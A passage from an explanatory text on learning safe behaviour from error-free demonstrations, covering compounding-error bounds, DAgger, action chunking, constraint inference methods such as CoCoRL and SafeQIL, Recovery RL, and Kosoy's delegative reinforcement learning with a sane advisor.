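3. After a departure, the worst case is that every step costs 1 where the human would have paid nothing. This adds at most T.

The expected added cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

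For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10, equivalent to ten of the hundred steps incurring the maximum cost. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it occurred, the total added cost would be at most εT, or 0.1. Doubling the episode length quadruples the bound but only doubles εT.

The quadratic bound allows for all departures coming at the start. If they are equally likely at every step and the copy never recovers, the added cost is about 5, which still grows roughly with the square of T. Ross and colleagues cite an example of this growth from Kääriäinen. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in testing it has to use its own previous prediction. With ε at 0.1%, it averages about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items, compared with the 0.1 expected from its training error rate.

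Ross and colleagues also prove when the added cost grows at most linearly with T. For this result, ε must be the copy's error rate in the states it visits itself. The added cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. With the same T and ε as before, this bound is 0.1 if u is 1 and 1 if u is 10. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

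The better bound therefore depends on the policy being able to recover from mistakes. A wrong move along the top row sets the cart back by at most two moves, but if the cart moves onto the ice, it is lost, and a human who takes over afterwards cannot save it.

### How DAgger collects the missing answers

Ross and colleagues' solution is to collect training data in the states that the copy reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

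1. The human performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The human says what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. A new policy learns from all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

DAgger was tested in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert demonstrated the steering. The policy trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off however many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round, or about 1,000 examples. Its policy almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never fell after 15. The policy trained by SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that chooses at random between several policies,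 still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger has remained in use. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

But DAgger can break the no-error rule while it collects its data. From the second round on, the learner steers, and the human's answers are only recorded as training data. If the learner steers off the edge, the kart falls. This does no lasting harm in the game, because the kart reappears in the middle of the track, but a real car can't be reset this way. The human's corrections will improve the next policy, but only after the error has happened.

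In a variant of DAgger, the human's action takes effect at randomly selected steps. In the cart task, selecting half of the steps prevents about half of the learner's moves onto the ice. It prevents no more because the selection doesn't depend on whether the cart is in danger.

DAgger's mathematical guarantee does not protect these runs either. The guarantee is that after enough rounds, at least one policy will have a low error rate in the states it visits. Earlier policies can be much worse, and DAgger has to run them to get its data. DAgger is therefore a good way to prepare a starting policy in an accurate simulator, but on a real machine it needs some other protection against the learner's mistakes.

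### When the length of the episode stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, episode length need not matter at all. For many years before that, researchers had taken the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger to plain cloning.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the human's policy is one of N possible policies, each of which takes a single definite action in every state. Cloning picks any policy that agrees with the human throughout n recorded episodes. A policy that would disagree at least once in a fraction p of episodes has a chance of only (1 − p)ⁿ of passing this test. The chance that any of the bad policies passes is at most N times as large. Setting this to a small number δ gives

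p ≈ ln(N/δ) / n

With a million possible policies, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ at 5%, p is about 1.7%. With 95% confidence, the copy would depart from the human in at most 1.7% of episodes, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000. With only one policy to test, N is 1 and the formula becomes the 3/n bound for error-free records.

Foster and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It has four conditions:

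- The training uses the log loss. Added up over an episode, this measures how probable the whole sequence of human actions is under the copy.
- The human's policy is among those the learner can choose.
- The total reward in an episode has a fixed limit, R, that does not grow with the number of steps. The copy then loses at most R times the chance of a disagreement.
- The same parameters govern every step. A longer episode then gives more opportunities for error but also more training examples, and the two effects cancel out. If each step had its own parameters, a longer episode would mean more to learn.

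The result applies directly to safety. If an episode earns 1 when it contains no safety error and 0 otherwise, R is 1. When the human makes no safety errors, the copy's chance of making one in an episode is then no higher than its chance of departing from the human, which shrinks as 1/n. Ten times as many demonstrations would reduce the 1.7% to 0.17%, but no finite number would reduce it to zero.

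The second condition is the hardest to satisfy in practice. If a driver brakes for sirens and the agent has no microphone, no policy available to the agent can match hers. Foster and colleagues note that episode length can then matter again. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in experiments that behaviour cloning did much worse on longer tasks, while DAgger declined less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which the learner could represent the expert's policy, had found that task length had little effect. The paper concludes that the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy may matter more than a shortage of data.

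Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner that cannot fully copy the demonstrator must make some mistakes, and has to interact with the environment to find out which ones to make. This is a serious problem when mistakes can be unsafe, because the demonstrations were meant to make that interaction safe, and recording more of them would not be enough.

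### Small errors in continuous actions

A copy can match the cart's moves exactly because they are discrete, but a steering angle is continuous. If the human turned the wheel 12.37 degrees, the copy may turn it 12.36. If any mismatch counts as an error, the copy is wrong at almost every step, however small the differences, and the bound of Foster and colleagues gives no useful information.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small differences between the copied policy and the human's can grow exponentially, even in a system that looks easy to control. In their main result, disturbances fade both when nobody acts and under the human's control. The human's policy has no randomness and is smooth, meaning that similar states get similar actions. The learner has only the recordings and does not know how the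 system responds to actions. Its policy must also be smooth, though it may add random noise of the same kind in every state.

A copy can make such a system unstable, as an example with two cars shows. In the first car, the distance from the centre line halves at each step if nobody steers. The driver steers back towards the line by 0.55 times the distance, which multiplies it by 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the car is almost back on the line after one step. The second car is the same except that its steering is reversed, so its driver turns the wheel the opposite way. Both cars are stable without steering, and both drivers steer well. But either driver's policy, used in the other's car, multiplies the distance by 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 at each step. An error of 1 millimetre then grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

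If the recordings contain no drift away from the line, a learner can't tell which car it is in. In this toy example, the learner could avoid the problem by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a more complicated pair of systems in which doing nothing would be safe but would imitate the human poorly in the recorded states. Any smooth policy the learner picks to imitate the human makes one of the two systems unstable.

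They prove that in the worst case the copy's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the copy must be. This holds for every learning algorithm that uses only recordings, even one that knows the costs. They also prove a version close to the no-error rule, in which the human's cost is always zero but, with some fixed probability, the copy's cost grows at the same exponential rate up to the cap. They show that if the system is unstable when nobody acts, like a pole balanced on end, no kind of policy can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

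The two theories do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The copy can match them exactly | Continuous, so a small difference always remains |
| Training error | Based on the probability of the human's actions | Based on the distance between the copy's actions and the human's |
| Policies the learner may choose | Any class that contains the human's policy | Smooth policies, including the human's |
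| Effect of a longer episode | None, under the four conditions | Exponential growth in the worst case |

Neither learner can interact with the system, and both could in principle choose the human's own policy. The decisive difference is whether training can find a policy that acts exactly as the human does. Rounding the steering to 100 fixed positions would make exact agreement possible, but would add a rounding error that can grow in the same way.

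A lower bound of this kind shows that bad systems exist, but a particular robot may not be one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. The policy can predict a block of actions and carry them out without checking the state again, which robotics researchers call action chunking. Another option is a diffusion policy, which generates actions with randomness that can vary from state to state. In their simulation of a difficult system, plain cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and using blocks of four or eight actions improved it further. But applying no control at all ended with smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable on its own.

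Researchers are still studying why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a copied policy can satisfy a standard bound on training error while its error still grows as 2ᵀ, a factor of about 1,000 in 10 steps. It also proves that predicting the human's actions from past states reduces this growth, and that acting on delayed information helps a policy as much as chunking does. Chunking and acting on delayed information both make an agent slower to react. A car that chooses five actions per second and executes them in blocks of eight would drive for 1.6 seconds without responding to a child in the road.

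More varied demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the human's policy is smooth and stabilising and the recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies varied demonstrations together with chunking. The need for variety conflicts with caution, as it did in the helicopter pilot's flights. A driver could deliberately drift from the centre of the lane and then steer back, but this is safe only where there is enough room.

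### Learning the goal without the danger

A policy learned from safe demonstrations can be unsafe for reasons other than compounding error. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) describe an agent that has to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding certain unsafe cells. At each step, it has a 20% chance of moving at random. The agent learned from 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell, but the policy it learned had an 82.6% probability of entering one within 64 steps.

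The agent used inverse reinforcement learning instead of cloning the expert's actions. This method infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then finds the best policy for that reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as the distance to certain cells, and fits the weights to explain the expert's behaviour. Here the inferred reward was high around the goal but about the same in the unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones. The agent had therefore not learned to avoid the unsafe cells, and it planned a route straight through them. This failure did not require any error in copying the expert's actions.

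Zhou and Li calculate that even the expert's own policy had a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learned policy was more than three times as likely to enter one. At the expert's rate, 100 safe 64-step runs in a row would be almost impossible, so the 10,000 demonstrations, all safe, were probably selected for that or ended well before 64 steps.

Their repair is an algorithm called CEGAL, which adds examples of failure that nobody has to act out.

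1. The experimenter writes down a safety limit, such as "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps must be at most 5%", and supplies a first policy that meets it. Staying in the starting cell is enough.
2. The learner infers a reward from the demonstrations and finds the best policy for it.
3. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a mathematical model of the task, tests whether the policy meets the limit.
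4. If it doesn't, the program produces a set of likely routes into danger. The learner then looks for a reward whose best policy stays close to the demonstrations and far from those routes.
5. The process repeats and ends with the safe policy closest to the expert's behaviour among those it has found.

Zhou and Li also tested CEGAL on two standard control tasks. In one, a cart must keep a pole upright without letting it lean too far when the cart is near the edges of its permitted area. In the other, a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb a hill without speeding near the top. Each task had 2,000 demonstrations, again all safe. The table shows the probability of a safety violation without the repair and under the strictest limit they report.

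| Task | Without the repair | Limit | With CEGAL | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 82.6% | 5% | 4.2% | Not reported |
| Pole | 49.1% | 5% | 0.04% | Pole stays up for 83 steps instead of 165 |
| Hill | 69.2% | 20% | 4.9% | Car never reaches the top in time |

In these tests, CEGAL greatly reduces the danger but does not eliminate it, and the strict limits greatly reduce performance. Its guarantee also applies only to the model of the task. For the pole and the hill, Zhou and Li had to build that model from sampled data, so its probabilities may differ from the real ones. The experimenter must also specify the unsafe states in advance, so the agent's safety comes from the written limit rather than the demonstrations.

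### Low average error and no safety errors

Training and testing usually measure an average, which does not show where the mistakes occur. Suppose two copies of the top-row route each choose a wrong action in 0.1% of the human's moves, so they have the same score on the test recordings. In 10,000 trips of 9 moves, each copy makes about 90 mistakes. If the first copy's mistakes are all driving into the wall above the top row, it loses about 90 moves and never falls. If the second copy's mistakes are all driving down from the starting square, it falls about 90 times.

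The second copy's average error would have to drop from 0.1% to about 0.001% for it to fall only once in 10,000 trips. The experimenter could instead give more weight in training to mistakes at the starting square. This would be more efficient, but the experimenter would have to know that the square is dangerous, and the recordings show only that the human went up.

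## What can error-free demonstrations not teach about danger?

From the starting square of the cart grid, the careful human always goes up. Left runs into the wall and wastes a turn, right leads to a harmless free square, and down goes over the edge. The human never makes any of these three moves, so nothing in the recordings tells them apart. An action missing from error-free demonstrations may be fatal, slow or merely untried.

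This matters most when the agent tries to improve on the human. The 7-move route passes through the four middle squares of row 2, which the human's route along the top row never enters. The recordings contain no evidence that those squares are safe, or that two of the squares below them are ice. If the agent avoids every unvisited square, it gives up 14 of the 24 squares, six of them safe, and keeps taking 9 moves. If it assumes unvisited squares are safe, it takes the direct route and falls on its third move. Even thousands more trips along the top row would not show it which unvisited squares are safe.

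### Working out what the human avoided

A person in a hurry who takes a detour probably has a reason. Inverse constraint learning uses this idea to infer forbidden regions from demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward under the constraints inferred so far. At the start there are none.
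2. If that policy goes somewhere the human never went, mark the place as forbidden.
3. Repeat until the policy matches the demonstrations.

Suppose such an algorithm has a map on which all 24 squares of the cart grid look like ordinary ground, and it ranks routes only by their number of moves. The shortest route is straight along row 3. The human didn't take it, so the algorithm forbids columns 2 to 5 of that row. The next shortest routes, along row 2 and along the bottom row, take 7 moves each. The human didn't take those either, so the algorithm forbids their unvisited squares too. The top-row route is now the shortest one left, and the algorithm has forbidden all 14 unvisited squares. These include the ice and the drop, but also six safe squares. The algorithm wrongly forbade those six because it assumed the human was trying to save moves, when the human was being careful.

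A much smaller set of prohibitions explains the same trips. Forbidding rows 2, 3 and 4 in any one column from 2 to 5 is enough to make 9 moves the minimum. If the algorithm picks column 2, the ice stays allowed. The cart could then go round the blocked squares, come down in column 3 and cross the ice. On this map that route also takes 9 moves, so the algorithm would rate it as highly as the human's.

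*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an early paper on the problem, divides the space into cells and tries to mark each one safe or unsafe. The markings must fit both the safe demonstrations and a set of other paths inferred to be unsafe, but often many different sets of markings do.

The human's goals add another ambiguity. The human may avoid row 2 because it is forbidden, or because the top row is smoother and they prefer it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. That assumption fits badly with the no-error rule, which lets the human be as slow as they like, because the algorithm infers more false constraints when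 the human is needlessly cautious.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives a condition under which the data uniquely determine the constraint. The experts must perform many varied tasks and go to the limit of what the constraint allows in each one. The paper describes this requirement as too demanding. It would also be odd to ask this of someone demonstrating safe behavior, since the most informative driver would be one who always leaves exactly the minimum allowed gap.

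### Staying between the demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) handles the ambiguity in the opposite way. Its algorithm, CoCoRL, permits only behaviour that the demonstrations prove safe, and it works even when each demonstrator's goal is unknown.

The proof's one assumption is that every safety limit is linear. The experimenter chooses some measurable features of behaviour, and each limit caps a weighted sum of their expected totals. Nobody has to know the weights or the cap. Suppose the features for a delivery robot are minutes per trip near pedestrians (x) and minutes per trip at high speed (y), and the true but unknown limit is 2x + y ≤ 10. Three people, A, B and C, demonstrate safe driving.

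| Behaviour | x | y | 2x + y | Does CoCoRL allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| A on half of trips, B on the other half | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| A new policy | 3 | 4 | 10 | No |

The half-and-half policy scores 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and the average of two numbers below a cap is also below it. This holds for any weights and any cap that A and B both stay under. The same argument covers every mixture of the three demonstrations, and these mixtures fill a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. CoCoRL then searches this triangle for the policy that earns the most reward on the new task.

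The new policy in the last row is safe, but CoCoRL has to reject it because it lies outside the triangle. The limit might have been 5x + 3y ≤ 23, which all three demonstrations satisfy and the new policy, at 27, would break. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set than the triangle can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Even a robot that spent no time near pedestrians or at high speed would fall outside the triangle. CoCoRL would have to reject it too, because the demonstrations don't rule out a limit that sets a minimum, as on a motorway where driving too slowly is dangerous.

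The guarantee also limits how well the agent can perform. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point in a triangle is always at a corner, so the agent can do no better than the demonstrator who scores highest on that reward. This held in experiments on 10-by-10 grids, where an idealised imitator that picked the best demonstrated policy matched CoCoRL exactly on both the original goals and new ones. The imitator became unsafe only when the researchers changed how the grid responded to moves, while CoCoRL remained safe.

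These limits also apply to averages. A robot limited to an average of 10 units per trip can use 30 on one trip if it uses little on others. Only a cap of zero rules out an error, and a mixture can then enter only states that some demonstrator entered. On the cart grid, for example, any mixture of top-row trips stays in the top row.

CoCoRL also depends heavily on the rule that demonstrations contain no errors. If a fourth person drove at x = 6 and y = 4, for a score of 16, the permitted region would extend past the true limit. CoCoRL would then certify the point halfway between that person and B as safe, though its score is 12.5. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption of safe demonstrations among the method's main limitations.

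Even good demonstrators supply only samples of their behaviour, so the experimenter has to estimate the totals. The paper gives a formula for how many recorded runs this takes. With 10 features, 3 limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. Reaching 95% confidence that no policy exceeds a limit by more than 0.1 then takes about 47,000 runs per demonstrator. That figure is a worst case, and the method needed far fewer runs in practice.

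In a driving simulator, about 200 demonstrations supplied by programs were enough for CoCoRL to cross a junction safely and earn a high reward. When it learned only from left and right turns, it could still drive straight on. Sometimes the search found no policy inside the permitted region, and the car fell back on a separately supplied safe controller that kept it stationary before the junction.

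Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward instead of a constraint, usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Part of the reason is that a reward can make the demonstrated behaviour optimal without ruling out unsafe behaviour. Suppose a driver is allowed to take a risky shortcut on at most half of all trips, and takes it on exactly half. Any reward that makes this behaviour optimal has to rate the shortcut and the safer road equally, so taking the shortcut every time is optimal too.

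### SafeQIL: distrusting the unfamiliar

CoCoRL needs features that capture the danger. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes SafeQIL, which doesn't need such features and doesn't infer constraints. The agent receives the task's reward but no signal when it violates a constraint.

A classifier estimates φ, the probability that the current state belongs with those in the demonstrations. The agent learns mostly from the task's reward in familiar states and mostly from a penalty of ln φ in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is about −0.1 when φ is 90% and −4.6 when φ is 1%. Training also lowers the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds an estimate taken from the demonstrations, so that a large expected reward doesn't outweigh the doubt about safety. The agent can still pass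 through unfamiliar states, and it gains by returning to familiar ones.

A person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations without violations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares the results with VICRL, the constraint-inference method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference*, and with SAC, a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety. Each cell gives average reward per episode, then average safety cost.

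| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL was 30% to 92% safer than SAC, depending on the task. But the human's cost was zero in every task, and the only learned policy that came close was VICRL's in the circle task. In the last two tasks, SafeQIL's agent was more dangerous and less useful than the person it learned from. Its penalty for unfamiliar states did help. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it in the goal task, the cost rose from 34 to 45.

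These figures show that 40 perfect demonstrations reveal little about where the boundary is. SafeQIL's agent starts with an untrained policy and explores from its first step, so the results could differ for an agent that started from a copy of the human.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as much demonstration data, nearly all the methods generally performed worse. They suspect, but haven't tested, that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, so that the larger datasets contained different actions for similar states. If so, the extra demonstrations made the data less consistent and added no information about where the danger lay.

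### Recording violations on purpose

A more direct way to show where the danger begins is to record somebody crossing into it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built an influential method on such data. It has two policies, one that pursues the task and one that steers back to safety. A third component, the safety critic, decides which of them acts by estimating the risk of each proposed action:

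risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ × (expected risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if state s is itself a violation and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, any move from the ice has a risk of 0.9, because the drop is one step away. The move from row 3, column 2 onto the ice has a risk of 0.81. If the limit is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over before the cart reaches the ice. The critic can therefore predict a fall several steps ahead, but only if its training data contain some falls.

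Thananjeyan and colleagues staged dangerous situations. In navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and drove it toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where a simulated arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, they guided the arm to the block and then added random noise to its movements. None of this data had to show the task being done well. They used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance dropped sharply with fewer.

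Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of earlier methods. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid 3D-printed obstacles, the ratio was about 3 times higher, though over only three runs. Recovery RL did not eliminate violations. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it.

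Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, also train their agents on both runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately break a constraint. They found that too little data can make an agent too cautious to be useful. In a simple task of steering around a block, an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. Each time it failed to reach the goal, its estimate of the safe set shrank, until it predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it was.

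One remedy, "optimistic forgetting", deletes the latest 25 episodes from the agent's memory when their results are poor. This cut the number of demonstrations needed from 125 to 25. But an episode may go badly because the agent hit something, and deleting it then removes evidence of danger. The experiments were all simulated, and their main results measure reward, not violations.

Quessy and colleagues also replaced the hand-written demonstrators with a program that practised for 4 million steps and then produced both successes and violations. Its training reward encouraged varied behaviour, depended on the distance to the goal, and included a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for breaking the constraint. Nobody could collect data this way on a machine that can break. The agent trained on this more varied data learned more slowly at first but had a larger safe set after 50 episodes.

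*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) uses demonstrations that label each violation. The agent chooses between "skills", which are sequences of 10 actions, and a classifier predicts how risky each skill is in the current state. A choice counts as unsafe if a violation follows within 10 steps. All other choices count as unlabelled, not as safe, because a choice that led to no accident may still have come close to one.

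Training the classifier on unlabelled examples requires a statistical correction, because some of them are unsafe. If about 5% of choices are unsafe, then so are roughly 50 in every 1,000 unlabelled examples, and the method uses the labelled violations to estimate and subtract their effect. Error-free demonstrations would contain no violations to label, so this estimate would be impossible.

When the agent acts, it samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, samples again around those, and repeats this six times. On four simulated robots, Zhang and Guo compared the reward per step with the number of violations during training. Their method beat Recovery RL on all four, though only by 0.72 to 0.71 on the humanoid. All the agents still fell over while learning.

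### Can deliberate violations fit the no-error rule?

If the harm is real, a deliberate violation breaks the rule just as an accidental one does. But it need not make the starting policy worse, as long as it is labelled and used to train only a risk estimate, not the policy that copies the human. The damage is still an objection. Showing each of the seven forbidden moves on the cart grid once would mean losing seven carts, and somebody would still have to drive along row 2 to show that it is usable.

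Losing those carts in a simulator does no real damage, provided the simulator contains the ice. In a grid, whoever put the ice there already knew the boundary and could have listed the forbidden moves. But some simulators can reveal boundaries that their builders didn't know. An engineer who knows a forklift's weight and the height of its load can simulate cornering to find the speed at which it tips over. Simulated violations then provide new knowledge without conflicting with the rule. They are much less useful for a crowd of pedestrians, because nobody can derive people's reactions from physics.

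Staged violations work on a similar principle. Hitting a foam dummy in an empty car park harms nobody, so a driver can do it on purpose without breaking the rule. But a classifier trained on such crashes may learn to recognise foam instead of people, much as a cloned driver can learn to brake in response to a dashboard light. A dummy also never steps out of the way, so the agent may misjudge how much room a real person needs.

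A human can provide some information about the boundary without crossing it. They can drive the cart to row 3, column 2, stop, and mark the next move as forbidden, or label imagined behaviour as in ReQueST. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the data can also include unsafe behaviour from a robot's earlier tasks, so no new harm is necessary. But labelling works only for dangers the human knows about, and old records cover only dangers that have already caused harm and left a usable recording.

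All of these methods can miss a dangerous pair of drugs. Nobody would give both to a patient just to label the result, and a simulator may not include an undiscovered interaction. Records from nurses who avoid the pair because they know it is dangerous look the same as records from nurses who never had a reason to combine the two. An agent that learns from either set of records has to treat the combination as forbidden, along with any harmless combination that nobody has tried.

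## Can the learner improve with a guarantee of safety?

An agent has to depart from the human demonstrations to get better at the task, and ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to make those departures safe.

Suppose the cart starts with a perfect copy of the top-row route and then picks a random move 10% of the time. In the starting square, one random move in four goes over the edge, so at least 2.5% of trips end in a fall. The chance of at least one fall in 100 trips is about 92%. Exploring a tenth as often only delays a fall, since the chance still reaches 92% after about 1,000 trips.

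Switching off random moves isn't enough to guarantee safety either. In most modern agents, one neural network chooses the action in every state, so an update that improves one decision can make another worse. This happened when Anisimov and colleagues retrained their Frozen Lake agent on a second task in the ordinary way.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a "trap" as a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can earn, as the ice does. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms with guarantees for a broad class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their guarantees still hold because the theory either assumes the agent is reset after each episode or judges it only from its current situation.

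A safety guarantee that holds from the first step needs some other support. The agent can ask a mentor before it does anything doubtful, or its designers can limit how far its policy moves from the human's.

### Delegating to an advisor

In each round of Kosoy's setting, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor acts, and the agent sees the advisor's action and the result. The advisor has to be "sane", much as in her 2017 work, meaning that it never takes a catastrophic action and takes an optimal one with probability above ε.

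The agent begins with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how often the advisor takes each action in each state. The agent works in short intervals.

1. At the start of an interval, it picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
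2. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses still on the list. If the advisor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. After each round, it updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 relies on the advisor's sanity. An action the advisor might take cannot be catastrophic, so the agent may take it too, even if it has never seen the advisor take it.

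Suppose the cart is in row 3, column 2, and the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, there is ice ahead and the advisor always goes up from here. Under the second, there is ordinary ground ahead and the advisor goes right on 20% of visits and up on the rest. When the agent picks the ground hypothesis, the best move is to go right, but the advisor would never do that under the ice hypothesis, so the agent delegates. Each time the advisor goes up, the ground hypothesis becomes less likely, and with η at 5% the agent drops it after 14 such delegations. If the advisor ever goes right, the agent rules out the ice hypothesis immediately and can use row 3 from then on.

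Dropping hypotheses lets the agent act without being certain, but the guarantee is therefore not absolute. If the ground is ordinary, there is a 4.4% chance that the advisor goes up 14 times in a row and the agent drops the true hypothesis. Here the mistake only leads to some extra moves, but in another task the dropped hypothesis could be the one that included the danger. Kosoy proves that the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), where N is the number of hypotheses.

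### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations (requests for help) grows only about as fast as H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

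Because the comparison is with the best policy, the agent can end up far better than its advisor, which it could not do by always delegating. For example, in a task where every action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random is sane if ε is small enough, but an agent that always delegates to that advisor earns no more than it would by acting at random.

The number of delegations stays low because the agent starts with limited uncertainty, ln N for N hypotheses, and each delegation removes at least a certain amount of it on average. A more skilful advisor, one with a higher ε, greatly reduces the supervision needed. With 10 hypotheses and η at 1%, the formula in Kosoy's 2017 proof allows about 62,000 delegations if ε is 1%, but only about 2,900 if ε is 20%. Both figures exclude runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis.

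The bound on regret also grows with N^(3/2). Even if every other factor were 1, H would have to exceed N⁶ before the bound ruled anything out. That is a million steps for 10 hypotheses, which are too few to describe a busy street, and a billion billion steps for 1,000. Actual performance may be much better than this worst case.

### When the advisor slips

The proof requires the advisor's probability of taking a catastrophic action to be exactly zero, and a very small probability is not enough. This is the first requirement a real human would fail to meet.

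Suppose the advisor accidentally drives onto the ice once in a billion visits, and the ice hypothesis includes this fact. The advisor then has some chance of going right under every hypothesis, so the check in step 2 passes, and the agent drives onto the ice the first time it picks the ground hypothesis. In a forum discussion, a reader asked Kosoy whether such a trap would leave the agent's own risk without limit, and she agreed that it would.

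Kosoy added that the result extends easily to an advisor whose chance of an unsafe action, δ, is much smaller than ε. The agent could then trust only actions that the advisor takes more often than a threshold between δ and ε. The designers would need to know both δ and ε to get the best bound. If they don't, they can let the agent's settings depend on H, but then they learn only that regret eventually vanishes, not how large it is for a given H.

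Kosoy's earlier inverse version of the method already allows for human error. The advisor's chance of taking an unsafe action at any step is roughly e^(−β), where β measures the advisor's reliability. The agent's chance of taking one over the whole horizon of H steps is at most roughly H^(2/3)/β. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, this bound is below 1 only when β is above 100, which requires a human error rate below about 4 in 10⁴⁴ per step. No person could achieve or demonstrate that rate. These are rough worst-case bounds, and Kosoy had not worked out the equivalent bounds for the newer method.

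According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), Kosoy also has a variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that the advisor could not handle alone, though the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

### Making the total risk small

Plaut and colleagues use an objective that multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They compare the agent with the mentor, so the mentor does not have to be error-free. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, the agent's chance should come close to 99%. The gap over the entire run, not just the average gap per step, has to shrink towards zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

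The agent never learns how risky its actions were. As Plaut and colleagues note, the world shows whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are therefore the only feedback, and the agent needs a reason to apply an answer from one situation to another. They call this reason local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

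|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

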